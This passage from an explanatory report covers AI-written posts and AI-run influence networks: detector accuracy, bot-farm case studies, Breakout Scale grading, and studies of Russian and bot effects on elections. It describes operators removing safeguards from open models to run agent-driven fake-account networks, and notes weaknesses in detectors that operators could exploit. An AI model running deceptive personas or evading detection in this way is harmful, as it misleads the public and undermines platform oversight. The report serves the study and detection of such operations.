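The researchers started with discussions in 36 Reddit communities and Telegram chats, in 17 languages. The Reddit posts were from 2018 or earlier, so no modern language model could have written them. The Telegram messages ran up to April 2025, and some of the supposedly human ones may have been automated.

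For each user, a language model read up to ten earlier conversations and wrote a short description of the person, including topics they liked and disliked. A second model received this description and a thread in which the user had posted, and wrote a reply in the user's place, at the same point and about the same length. In half the set-ups, it also received the user's five most similar past conversations. The researchers replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks, which can give AI text away, unless the user had used them too.

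They did this with two models, one small and one large, which gave 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages. Both messages in a pair answer the same thread, so a detector can't tell them apart by topic.

Existing detectors did poorly, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.68. The classifier from Sun and colleagues' study of Reddit scored lowest, but it was trained only on English and this test covered several languages.

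Trokhymovych and colleagues then trained their own classifiers on part of the data and tested them on users outside that part. The best classifier scored 0.97. The table compares it with the older detectors on messages of different lengths.

| Detector | Under 50 characters | 50 to 150 characters | Over 150 characters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
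| New classifier | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Even the group with the longest texts here starts at 150 characters, or about 25 words, far below the minimum length in La Cava and colleagues' Reddit study. Fast-DetectGPT's low scores therefore don't undermine that study, but they show why it needed a minimum.

The new classifier scored 0.92 on the shortest messages, but it was trained on text from the same two language models that wrote the test messages. The imitations also differed from the real messages in ways that an operator could easily fix, such as having far fewer links and being a little shorter on average.

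The researchers tested their four new classifiers on tweets from fox8, which were not in the training data. The best three had an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.72. The fourth, a simpler program that used hand-picked language features, scored 0.60. The older detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on the same tweets. Even 0.72 is too low for judging single posts, and fox8 was a carelessly run botnet from early 2023.

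Averaging the scores of all an account's messages greatly improved detection. One of the new classifiers separated fox8's accounts from human ones with an AUC of 0.99, or about 0.97 with only 20 messages per account. Weak evidence from single tweets adds up over many tweets, just as it does over the tokens of a long comment. This works best for accounts that always use AI. If a person writes most of the posts, the average hides the few that a model wrote.

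Some short posts will probably remain undetectable. Messages were harder to detect when they came from the larger language model rather than the smaller one, or when the model had access to the user's past conversations. Both results suggest that detection will get harder as models improve. A reply such as "congratulations" is also the same whoever writes it, so a detector cannot tell from the text whether it is AI-written.

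### From AI-written posts to AI-run accounts

Most of the 41% of long LinkedIn posts counted as AI-written probably come from people like the consultant with her chatbot draft, not from bots. LinkedIn is the platform where people most often post under their real names and jobs, and for years it had an AI writing tool built into the box where they type. LinkedIn also distinguishes between bots and people who write with AI. In July 2026 it told users that it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day, but that many members use AI to refine their thoughts and that this isn't always bad (Fortune, 2026).

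The Reddit study gives better evidence because La Cava and colleagues also looked at who posted the flagged comments. In any month, at most 2% to 3% of users had posted one, and typically only 10% to 40% of those users' long comments were flagged. An account run entirely by a language model should have a much higher share of its comments flagged, unless the strict threshold missed most of its output. The pattern fits people who sometimes paste in a chatbot's answer.

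AI-run accounts can also be missing from these figures because short posts are excluded. The accounts that X removed in July 2026 were posting automated replies, and an ordinary post on X is limited to 280 characters, or about 50 words. Nearly all such replies would be shorter than Pangram's minimum length, and all of them would be shorter than the Reddit study's minimum. A platform could therefore have many AI-run accounts arguing in its replies and still appear almost entirely human-written in a survey of long posts.

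## AI-run networks in use, and how many people see them

Operators usually run AI accounts in groups, so investigators tend to find whole networks at once. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 accounts that was active on X before the 2024 US elections. The accounts had conservative personas and used language models to reply to real users' posts. They targeted Republicans in primaries and Democrats in general elections. Companies and researchers have since reported many more networks, sometimes with evidence of how many people saw the posts.

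### The parts of a network

Each account has a persona, an invented person or organisation with a name, a picture and a biography. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network of fictitious analysts and journalists on Instagram, who had AI-generated profile photos and talked to the camera in AI-generated videos. In a fully AI-run network, a language model writes posts and replies to suit each persona, and other software publishes them on a schedule.

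Often a few accounts in a network post the message, and the rest like, repost or comment on those posts to make them look popular. The operators of an Israeli network that Meta removed called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Their automated accounts used AI to write comments that fitted each post, partly so that the platform would show the main accounts to more people.

People still choose the aims and targets, but they may do little of the daily work. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a person in Bangladesh whose software used Anthropic's Claude models to invent Bengali political news in batches. A second program queued the finished videos for YouTube. Anthropic counted at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines, and described the operation as semi-autonomous.

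Meta found generative AI in every influence network it described in its August 2026 report. Some of the networks used it for little more than profile pictures, so not all of them were networks of AI-run accounts.

### X's Chinese bot farm

On 27 August 2026, X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Two hundred of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, claiming that data centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid, and that ordinary families were subsidising rich technology companies.

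The 200 accounts made up 0.1% of the farm. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no figures for reach or engagement and did not explain what the other accounts were doing. Its full headline still described the farm as posting "to thousands of followers". The title of another early report, Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), implies that the accounts had some effect.

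Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, searched for the posts in a Clemson archive of suspended X accounts, using an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots, "capacityauction". *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Most of the posts were links, several to local news about an electricity auction, and others carried AI-generated cartoons.

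Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and concluded that "no real humans saw these posts", which goes slightly beyond his evidence. The 59 accounts are fewer than a third of the 200, a search for one hashtag would miss accounts that used others, and someone can see a post without liking or replying to it. But accounts that lasted for only two or three posts had little chance to find an audience. X's announcement of the discovery got 3.2 million views, almost certainly far more than the posts did.

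OpenAI had already come across what looks like part of the same network. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which OpenAI published in June, describes a group of ChatGPT users who were probably employees of a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. They used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips about data centres and electricity prices. Accounts that were likely fake then posted these on X with the same hashtag. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond the accounts that ran it. This finding is more credible because OpenAI depends on data centres and would have had more reason to exaggerate the campaign than to play it down.

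In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, complains that politicians quickly exaggerated the disclosure, turning 200 accounts into 200,000 that had manufactured American opposition to data centres. She points out that many Americans were already worried about electricity prices. X hasn't disclosed whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation.

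### The selection problem

The data-centre accounts reached hardly anyone, partly because X suspended them so early that they had little time to build an audience. Networks that escape detection have longer to build one but don't appear in reports, so the published cases may understate how many people AI-run networks reach.

Suppose 100 networks start up. Platforms catch 90 of them within a week, after 100 views each, and the other ten run for a year and get a million views each. The 90 published cases would total 9,000 views, but all 100 networks would total just over 10 million. Researchers could describe every published case accurately and still be wrong about networks in general.

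Selection can also work in the other direction, because popular accounts attract journalists and user complaints, which makes them more likely to get caught. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its report are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger, but missing a few successful networks would distort an estimate of total reach much more than missing many failures.

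The way researchers choose accounts can introduce a similar bias. For *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, looked for suspected Iran-aligned accounts on Bluesky. One of the signs it used was "limited organic engagement", meaning little response from real users. Because the accounts were chosen partly for low engagement, they can't show how much engagement Iran-aligned accounts usually get.

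Outsiders can at least check a removed network's audience if they have its full data. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks it had linked to China and Iran. According to DiResta, about 84% of the tweets (592,333 of 705,864) received no likes, while the most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. These networks predate ChatGPT, and they have the same selection problem because Twitter had caught all of them. Still, they suggest that an average, or a sample of a few dozen accounts, could easily miss the few posts that matter.

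### The campaigns reported as autonomous

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that groups linked to Iran and China, along with private Israeli companies, had used AI agents to run social media campaigns. Edelson (2026) summarised the investigation for the Israeli news site Ynet in *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד*. The agents reportedly ran networks of thousands of fake profiles on X, Instagram, Facebook and TikTok, opening the accounts, producing posts and answering users with almost no human involvement.

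The operators used open Chinese models, which anyone can download and modify. They removed the safeguards and connected the models to agent software that could operate apps and carry out long tasks. Because such models run on the operator's own computers, no AI company can see the requests or cut off the user. OpenAI and Anthropic base their reports on misuse of their own models, so those reports would not include campaigns like these.

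Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026) reports that the Iranian network posed as Americans. The Israeli case is disputed. Edelson reports that a Tel Aviv company used agents to take control of a thousand accounts, which joined discussions of elections. Walla reports that an Israeli company, IntelEye, confirmed using the Chinese model DeepSeek but described the work as defensive research and denied running influence campaigns.

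The accounts reportedly ran themselves from day to day, but people had still chosen the models, altered them and set their aims. The figures of a thousand and several thousand are numbers of accounts and don't show how many people saw the posts. An agent that can open an account and reply to strangers still has to get past the platform's defences and attract readers.

Weeks earlier, Meta had written that it had not yet seen such agents used "extensively at scale" by hostile groups. Both reports could be right, because a few thousand accounts spread over four platforms is a small number for Meta. Meta may also have missed some of them, in which case its conclusion would be an example of the selection problem.

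Recorded Future (2026), a security company, concluded that AI had very likely sped up Iran's existing operations, including influence campaigns, without creating new capabilities. AI agents fit that description if they mainly replace the staff who used to run fake accounts by hand.

### How companies grade impact

OpenAI and Anthropic grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. Its six categories are based on how far an operation's material spreads. Category One covers material that stays on one platform and within one community. Higher categories cover material that spreads to other communities, then to the mainstream media and celebrities. The top category is for operations that call for violence or prompt a policy response.

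OpenAI put a second Chinese campaign, about American tariffs and technology, in Category One. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement.

Anthropic put a Malaysian operation in Category Two. A company in Istanbul sold access to a platform that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and targeted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The operator's dashboard recorded millions of views for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures. The software also let users choose how many artificial views a politician should receive, and one request was for a million, so at least some of the recorded views may have been artificial.

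Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a higher grade, Category Three, because videos matching its output appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that the videos had reached a wider audience. Nimmo's original third category also required material to break out into new communities, so Anthropic seems to have applied it more loosely. A Category Three operation does not necessarily have more viewers than a Category Two operation.

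AI companies also have trouble measuring audiences, because they can see what an operator asked a model to write but have to search other companies' platforms for the result. Anthropic found Russian state-media staff using Claude to produce articles and broadcast scripts. It matched one text exactly to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but could not determine what share of the outlets' output had involved Claude.

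Meta can see more because it runs the platforms. Its report gives the number of followers for most of the influence networks it removed. The table covers seven of these networks. Some people may have followed both a Facebook Page and an Instagram account, so the follower counts may overlap.

| Origin and main targets | Accounts, Pages and Groups removed | Followers of Facebook Pages | Followers on Instagram |
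|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Israel; several countries | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| France and Spain; France and Africa | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
| Iran; Azerbaijan | 118 | 23,600 | 77,200 |
| Iran; United States | 35 | Not given | 79,400 |
| Russia; Hungary | 10 | 15,200 | None removed |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria; Europe and US | 88 | None removed | 500 |
| Russia; mainly France | 24 | 200 | 200 |

The network in the last row used AI-generated analysts who talked to the camera. Its operators built an elaborate fake think tank around them and spent about $6,400 on advertisements, but attracted only about 200 followers on each platform. The French and Spanish network, which Meta traced to freelancers probably working for Russians, did much better with Pages that had local names and subjects. It spent about $21,400 on advertisements, including patriotic, non-political ones to build an audience before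 it introduced politics. In these two cases, the size of the audience had little to do with how sophisticated the AI was.

A follower count doesn't show how many people saw a given post, because some followers never see it and others may be fake. The Israeli network had only about 1,300 accounts of its own, too few to explain most of its 248,000 Instagram followers, but it might have bought fake followers elsewhere.

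The Iranian network aimed at Americans is the clearest example of a network with a moderate audience. Its operators posed as students, activists and designers and posted political memes, some made with AI. In Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), Meta describes the campaign's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited". The operators also asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate, without success.

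The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to the size of its audience. An earlier Iranian network had about 300 accounts and pages but only 41,000 followers on Instagram, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The later one attracted nearly twice as many followers with 35 accounts.

### Campaigns with millions of views

The largest reported audiences come from the 2026 war with Iran. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of inauthentic accounts spread pro-Iranian material in the first week, with more than 145 million views. TikTok accounted for about 72% of the reach. Cyabra counted over 37,000 items of AI-generated or manipulated material, an average of roughly 3,900 views each, though a few popular videos probably account for much of the total. The figure depends on Cyabra's own method for identifying inauthentic accounts, a weakness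 its election estimates share.

Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength* reports that a single TikTok network received 25 million views in a matter of days. As evidence of coordination, Alethea, which sells detection software, notes that the accounts used an identical caption and that most were created around February 2026. TikTok recommends videos from accounts that users don't follow, so a new network can reach a large audience before anyone catches it. The small audience of X's data-centre accounts is therefore a poor guide to other platforms.

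Views can also be fake. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, found that fake engagement was fairly cheap to buy. A platform could check where a viral video's views came from, but outsiders usually see only the total.

AI-made videos can also become popular without AI-run accounts. RRM Canada, the Canadian government's unit for monitoring foreign information campaigns, examined Explosive Media, an Iranian-linked outlet that published AI-generated videos in the style of Lego films under its own name. The videos quickly drew many views. Russian and Iranian state media accounts helped promote the first one on X within 12 hours.

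Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, investigated PRISONBREAK, its name for an AI-assisted campaign against the Iranian government. It concluded that an Israeli government agency or a closely supervised contractor was most likely running the campaign. Engagement from real users appeared limited overall, but some posts got tens of thousands of views. The operators had shared these posts in large public communities on X and may have paid to promote them.

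Even a large audience would not show that a network had influenced people. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes at least 25 accounts that urged people to protest on 25 March. The protests did not take place.

### Russian and Chinese accounts from 2024 to 2026

Researchers can reduce the selection problem by looking for suspicious accounts that platforms have not removed. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* does this for pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X. Two Six is a national security contractor for the US government, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It counted accounts as inauthentic if they promoted either country without declaring a link to its government, and were automated or misrepresented who ran them.

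Two Six found that the accounts' post volumes halved between 2024 and 2026. If AI had simply made propaganda cheaper to produce, the accounts might have posted more. The number of active accounts did not increase much, staying between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. Operators appeared to reuse old accounts for new campaigns rather than have agents create new ones.

The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. The median pro-Russian account went from using two languages to six, which Two Six attributes to AI translation. Accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person would while sleeping. Two Six can only infer how much of this involved AI, since a person can add images or slow down an account's posting without AI.

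Most accounts had hardly any audience in any of the three years. The typical account received one like, share or other engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. But each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post, at least 50 times the typical rate. Some of this engagement came from other inauthentic accounts, but much of it was real. These accounts also wrote much of what the rest of the network reposted.

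Two Six reports that its models average 86% precision and 83% recall. At that precision, roughly one in seven of the accounts it flagged may have been misclassified. This could matter a lot if any of the 15 outliers were real, popular users, because those accounts influence the findings much more than the others do. Checking 15 accounts by hand is easier than checking 5,000.

The study excludes accounts created to push only one story, so it would probably have missed the data-centre accounts that X suspended after two or three posts. It also excludes accounts that post only about another country's politics and never mention Russia, Ukraine or China. An account that passed as an ordinary American voter could fall into that group, however many followers it had.

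### Influence and money

Many fake accounts exist to make money, like those in the fox8 botnet, which promoted cryptocurrency. On Meta's platforms, accounts seeking money far outnumber those seeking influence. The 12 influence networks in Meta's August 2026 report together had about 1,900 accounts, Pages and Groups. The same report describes much larger removals for fraud.

| What Meta removed | Purpose | Accounts and other assets |
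|---|---|---:|
| 12 influence networks | Influence | About 1,900 |
| Network posting AI-generated bait | Gift-card fraud | Over 500,000 |
| Accounts mass-produced in Pakistan | Probably stock for scammers | Over 575,000 |
| Accounts and other assets removed around a joint operation in May 2026 | Fraud | Over 1.4 million |

Fraud also dominates the annual totals. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), in 2025 the company removed 10.9 million accounts connected to scam centres and more than 159 million scam advertisements.

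These numbers are not a count of AI-run accounts, because scam centres also use people, many of them trafficking victims working under threat of violence. The accounts from Pakistan were mostly dormant, so they had posted little for anyone to see. Meta may also find large fraud networks more easily, because software that registers accounts in bulk tends to leave a pattern. In Pakistan, the software had generated Hindi names that no Hindi speaker would use. Still, these differences are unlikely to reverse such a wide gap.

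Some networks post political material to make money. The Israeli and Malaysian networks appear to have sold political influence to clients. The gift-card fraudsters, whom Meta linked to Nigeria, posted emotive political and religious material in public Facebook Groups, then told the people who responded that they had won a prize. They were looking for victims rather than trying to change minds, but other members of those Groups would still have seen the political posts. With over 500,000 accounts and Pages, such a network could put more political material in front of Americans than a small Iranian one.

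Meta's report has no section on accounts that post provocative material to earn a share of advertising revenue. These accounts may be harder to classify than scams, because a fake political account can earn money from its posts whether or not its owner believes them.

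## What real campaigns did to attitudes and votes

To learn whether a campaign changed anyone's mind, researchers have to link what people saw to what they later thought or how they voted. The most careful attempts concern Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose staff ran most of its fake American accounts by hand, before language models could write convincing posts. The accounts posted less on Russian holidays, as expected if salaried staff ran them, and *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* builds on this pattern.

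### Why exposure and opinion go together

People who see a campaign's posts differ from people who don't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Twitter users see Russian posts because they follow many pro-Trump accounts, and 90 of those 100 vote for Trump. Of the other 900, who see no Russian posts, 360 vote for him. The exposed users are more than twice as likely to vote for Trump (90% against 40%), but the posts may not have changed any votes, because these users probably liked Trump already.

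Surveying the same people several times lets researchers compare each person's later answers with their earlier ones. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as age or party, but not of differences that develop during the campaign. Someone who comes to like Trump more over the summer may start following more of his supporters and see the Russian posts they retweet. The change in opinion would then have caused the exposure.

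Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. A 2019 study in *First Monday* found that every 25,000 retweets of the agency's accounts were associated with a 1% rise in Trump's poll numbers. Reason (2019) criticised journalists who took this to mean the retweets had caused the rise. The study had tested "prediction, not causality", and called it unlikely that so few retweets alone could move 1% of the electorate. A good week for Trump could have raised both his poll numbers and his supporters' enthusiasm for retweeting.

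Researchers could measure a campaign's effect by randomly assigning people to see its messages. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* that such an experiment might be the best test, but that sending troll-style messages to real users would be highly unethical. Studies of real campaigns therefore rely on observation.

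### Russian posts in the 2016 election

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) tracked 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 election. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them three times between April and late October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The respondents also shared their Twitter names, so the researchers could collect the 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts those respondents followed. The researchers then searched this collection for posts from accounts that Twitter had linked to the agency.

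About 63% of users had at least one Russian post in their feeds, which the researchers scaled up to 32 million Americans. But most of the posts went to very few people. The table gives rough estimates, based on the study's totals, of how many Russian posts each group received.

| Respondents | Share of all Russian posts received | Posts per person over eight months |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most exposed 1% (about 15 people) | 70% | 32,000 |
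| Next 9% (about 135 people) | 28% | 1,400 |
| Remaining 90% (about 1,350 people) | 2% | 10 |

These figures are for potential exposure, which counts every post in someone's feed, whether or not they scrolled far enough to see it. The 15 people with the highest counts had well over 100 Russian posts a day in their feeds and are very unlikely to have read them all.

Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. Most of the posts reached respondents through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed. Even in the last month, when the agency was busiest, the average feed had about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

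Eady and colleagues looked for effects on attitudes by comparing each person's answers in April with their answers just before the election. The questions covered general ideology and eight issues, including the border wall and tariffs on China. Respondents also placed Trump and Clinton on the same scales. The distance between the two placements measured how polarised respondents thought the candidates were, not how much they disliked the other side (affective polarisation).

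People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move closer to Trump's positions than other people did, nor did they come to see the candidates as further apart. Two of the results were statistically significant, about as many as would be expected by chance, and neither showed an increase in perceived polarisation.

The researchers estimated how respondents would have voted with no Russian posts in their feeds. Compared with that estimate, Trump's vote at the actual level of exposure was 0.18 percentage points lower, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. On a broader measure, which also counted Clinton supporters who stayed at home or chose a third party, the result was 0.4 points lower.

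The vote measure could have hidden an effect. It recorded a gain for Trump when someone switched to him from Clinton, but the most exposed people were mostly Republicans, and those who already preferred Trump in April could only stay with him or leave him. Eady and colleagues also ran a version that accounted for each person's April preference, and the results were much the same.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

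Eady and colleagues ruled out a relationship with attitudes larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 outcomes. If people's answers on a 100-point scale typically changed by about 25 points between surveys, 0.2 standard deviations would be 5 points, so the researchers could have missed an average shift of 2 or 3 points.

The interval for votes is narrow, but the 2016 election was very close. Trump won Michigan by only about 0.23 points, though Eady and colleagues compared their result with his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they describe as his closest. Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a switch of 0.78 points, the top of the interval, would move the margin by about 1.6 points.

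But that figure applies only to Twitter users, who made up about 21% of American adults. If the agency's tweets affected nobody else, and affected users equally in every state, they would have moved the margin among all voters by about a third of a point. That is more than Trump's lead in Michigan but less than half his lead in Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, and he would have won the presidency without Michigan. So even at the top of the interval, the tweets probably didn't decide the election.

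This calculation accounts only for random error. The study counts posts as exposure even if people never saw them, which tends to make a real effect look smaller. The April survey also came too late to detect any influence the agency had before then. Few independents received many Russian posts, so the study provides little information about how they would have reacted to a campaign that reached them.

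Still, a large effect would have been surprising. Eady and colleagues cite a review of experiments with political advertisements that found an average effect on vote choice of about 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Those campaigns could choose their audience and make sure people saw the message. The agency's posts were far outnumbered by other posts about the same election, and they mostly reached people who already agreed with them.

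### The same agency in late 2017

Bail and colleagues studied a later period using a survey designed for another project. Their 1,239 respondents were Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week and answered questions in October and November 2017. Twitter gave the researchers a non-public list of 4,256 agency accounts. They used it to find respondents who had followed one of these accounts, or liked or retweeted its posts, or whose friends had mentioned one.

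About 19% of the respondents had such contact. It was most common among people who mainly followed politicians and commentators from their own side. Even among respondents who had contact, it made up only about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

Contact with the agency's accounts had no significant association with any of the six outcomes the researchers measured. Two outcomes measured affective polarisation by asking how warmly people felt towards the other party and whether they would mind working with its members or having one marry into the family. Another two covered political views, and the last two covered which political accounts people followed.

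This result is weaker than it first appears because the main analysis left out everyone who had been in contact with the accounts before the first survey, leaving 44 people with new contact and 1,106 without. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a modest effect. Bail and colleagues also found no effect in a longer analysis, from February 2016 to April 2018, with 213 people in the contact group. But the only outcome available for that analysis was how liberal or conservative people called themselves.

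The comparison group may also have seen more Russian posts than the data suggests. Twitter had deleted retweets of the agency's posts along with the originals, so Bail and colleagues could not identify people who saw them through a friend's retweet. They thought this unlikely to matter, because retweets were much rarer than mentions in their data. But Eady and colleagues found that by election day in 2016, retweets accounted for 75% to 80% of exposure. If that was still true a year later, many of the 1,106 people in the comparison group had probably seen the agency's posts, which would make any effect harder to detect.

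A working paper described in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* did find that users tweeted with a different frequency and tone after the agency's automated accounts contacted them. The working paper presents these findings as correlational. A new interest in politics might both attract the agency's attention and change how a user tweets.

### Bots and the Brexit and Trump votes

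Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021) produced the best-known estimates of bots' effect on votes in *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*. They analysed 2.7 million tweets about the Brexit referendum and 7.2 million about the 2016 US election, each clearly supporting one side. They studied older social bots, not AI-run accounts or the Russian agency's staff.

An account counted as a bot if it behaved suspiciously on most of the days it appeared in the data, for example by posting unusually many tweets or the same text three times. Only about 0.2% of accounts met this test, but they wrote 12.4% of the Brexit tweets and 8% of the American ones. Some of them may have belonged to very enthusiastic people. The classification agreed with Botometer's for 90% of the Brexit accounts, but this is weak evidence that it was accurate. When nearly every account counts as human, two methods can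 agree that often and still disagree about almost all the bots.

Gorodnichenko and colleagues then divided the campaigns into ten-minute intervals and estimated how people's tweeting changed after a burst of bot tweets. One extra tweet from a pro-Leave bot was followed by about two extra tweets from pro-Leave people, and most of the response was over within a few hours. Remain supporters hardly responded to pro-Leave bots. If the bots had an effect, it was mainly to get people on their own side to tweet more.

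To treat the bots as the source of the change, the researchers assumed that people could react to bots within ten minutes but bots could not react to people that quickly. They had some evidence for this from 11 June 2016, when people tweeted much less about Brexit while the England and Wales football teams were playing, but bot activity stayed at its usual level. If the bots had mostly been copying people, their activity should have fallen too.

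However, other results in the paper contradict the assumption. Bots made about 1 in 20 of the retweets in the first ten minutes after people posted popular tweets about Brexit, so at least some bots reacted to people within ten minutes. A program that retweets a hashtag can do it in seconds.

Bots and people may also have reacted to the same event. Gorodnichenko and colleagues controlled for the number of news stories that major outlets published in each interval, and their results barely changed. This makes the explanation less likely, but the control would not capture a striking moment in a televised debate or a joke that spread on Twitter before any newspaper covered it.

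The step from tweets to votes is much weaker. The researchers estimated that on the day before the referendum, 62.76% of people's tweets were pro-Leave, and that without bots the share would have been 60.69%. They also compared regions of the UK and found that an extra percentage point of pro-Leave tweets went with about 0.54 points more of the Leave vote. Multiplying the two gives

(62.76 − 60.69) × 0.54 = 1.12 percentage points

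The regional comparison doesn't show that adding pro-Leave tweets would add Leave votes, because regions with more Leave supporters have more of both. The estimate is also very imprecise because it relies on only 12 regions. The paper's chart gives a slope of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.50, so the data is compatible with no relationship. That uncertainty alone would turn the 1.12 points into a range of about −1 to +3.

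Even if the 1.12-point estimate were right, Leave would still have won without that effect, with 50.8% of the vote instead of 51.9%. Gorodnichenko and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the difference could have been large enough to influence the outcome.

For the US election, the same method gives an effect of 3.62 points, but in Clinton's favour. Bots supporting her became more active just before the vote, and the researchers estimated that without bots, 54.13% of people's tweets would have been pro-Trump instead of 48.09%. The National, however, reporting on an earlier working paper, wrote that bots might explain 3.23 points of Trump's vote and had played a "potentially decisive role" in his victory.

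Gorodnichenko and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish causal effects, and describe the link between tweets and votes as a prediction. Their evidence that people tweet more after like-minded bots do is suggestive, but their vote figures can't be used to estimate how bots affected either result.

### Bots and the campaign agenda in Ohio

A campaign could also affect politics by changing what candidates talk about. *Social bots as agenda-builders*, by Phillip Arceneaux of Miami University in Ohio and four colleagues, looks for this effect in Ohio's 2022 midterm elections. The team collected 935,021 tweets from May to November that year, posted by 32 campaign accounts, 47 newspaper accounts, members of the public, and 2,064 accounts that a program called Tweetbotornot had classified as bots.

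The team tracked how often each group mentioned 17 issues and how positive or negative its language was. They then used Granger tests, which check whether a group's later tweets can be predicted better from its own and another group's past tweets than from its own alone.

Changes in the bots' tone helped predict changes in the campaigns' tone, and the link was about twice as strong for negative language as for positive. Bots led the campaigns on four issues but led the press and the public on only one issue each. The public led the bots on eight issues, so the bots seem to have followed public discussion more than they shaped it.

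*Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, reports researchers' conclusion that bots "successfully influenced the agenda-formation process" but that their impact was "moderate". Arceneaux put it more strongly in an interview, saying that to some extent the bots "elbowed the campaigns" into discussing issues more than they might have wanted to (Donaldson 2026, *Study*).

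Granger tests don't justify that claim, because one group can tweet about a topic before another without influencing it. When the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, an automated account could have posted about abortion within minutes, while a campaign might have waited a day for its staff to agree on a statement. The bots' tweets would then have predicted the campaign's, even if nobody on the campaign had seen them.

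Some of the six links the team found may also be due to chance. With 17 issues and three groups for the bots to influence, there were 51 possible links. If the team used the usual 5% threshold without correcting for multiple tests, you would expect two or three links even if bots had no influence. The results also depend on how well Tweetbotornot recognised bots.

It's plausible that campaign staff watch Twitter and sometimes mistake bots for worried voters. A sudden interruption in the bots' activity, such as Twitter suspending many of them at once, would provide better evidence. If the campaigns then dropped the bots' issues while the public kept discussing them, it would be more likely that the bots had influenced the campaigns.

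Donaldson's article compares the findings with experiments in which people changed their views after talking to AI chatbots. But the Ohio team measured what accounts tweeted, not what voters thought. Almost all of their data also predates ChatGPT's release, so Arceneaux's view that AI has since made the problem worse is a reasonable guess.

### What the null results leave open

The two studies of the Internet Research Agency mainly measured policy views, polarisation and votes, but the agency may have had other aims. If it wanted Americans to distrust elections or one another, it could have succeeded without moving anyone towards Trump. Bail and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure trust in society or which issues people considered important.

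The agency also seems to have tried to discourage Black Americans from voting for Clinton. Eady and colleagues' broader vote measure included people who stayed at home, but they reported only an average over the whole sample. If the sample matched the adult population, it had around 180 Black respondents, probably too few to detect an effect unless it was very large.

Both studies covered only Twitter. Facebook had about 3.5 times as many American users in 2016, and the company estimated that 126 million people could have seen the agency's material there over two years. Bail and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that the agency's accounts persuaded American activists to attend rallies, which is a more direct effect than a change in survey answers. Eady and colleagues looked only at posts, so their result does not cover Russia's hacking and leaking of Democrats' emails.

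The effect of media coverage is harder to detect. Both studies compared people who had more contact with the agency's posts with people who had less, but news about Russian interference reached both groups. If the news made both groups equally more suspicious of the election, comparing them would not have revealed the change. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Testing this idea requires evidence about what people believe about bots.

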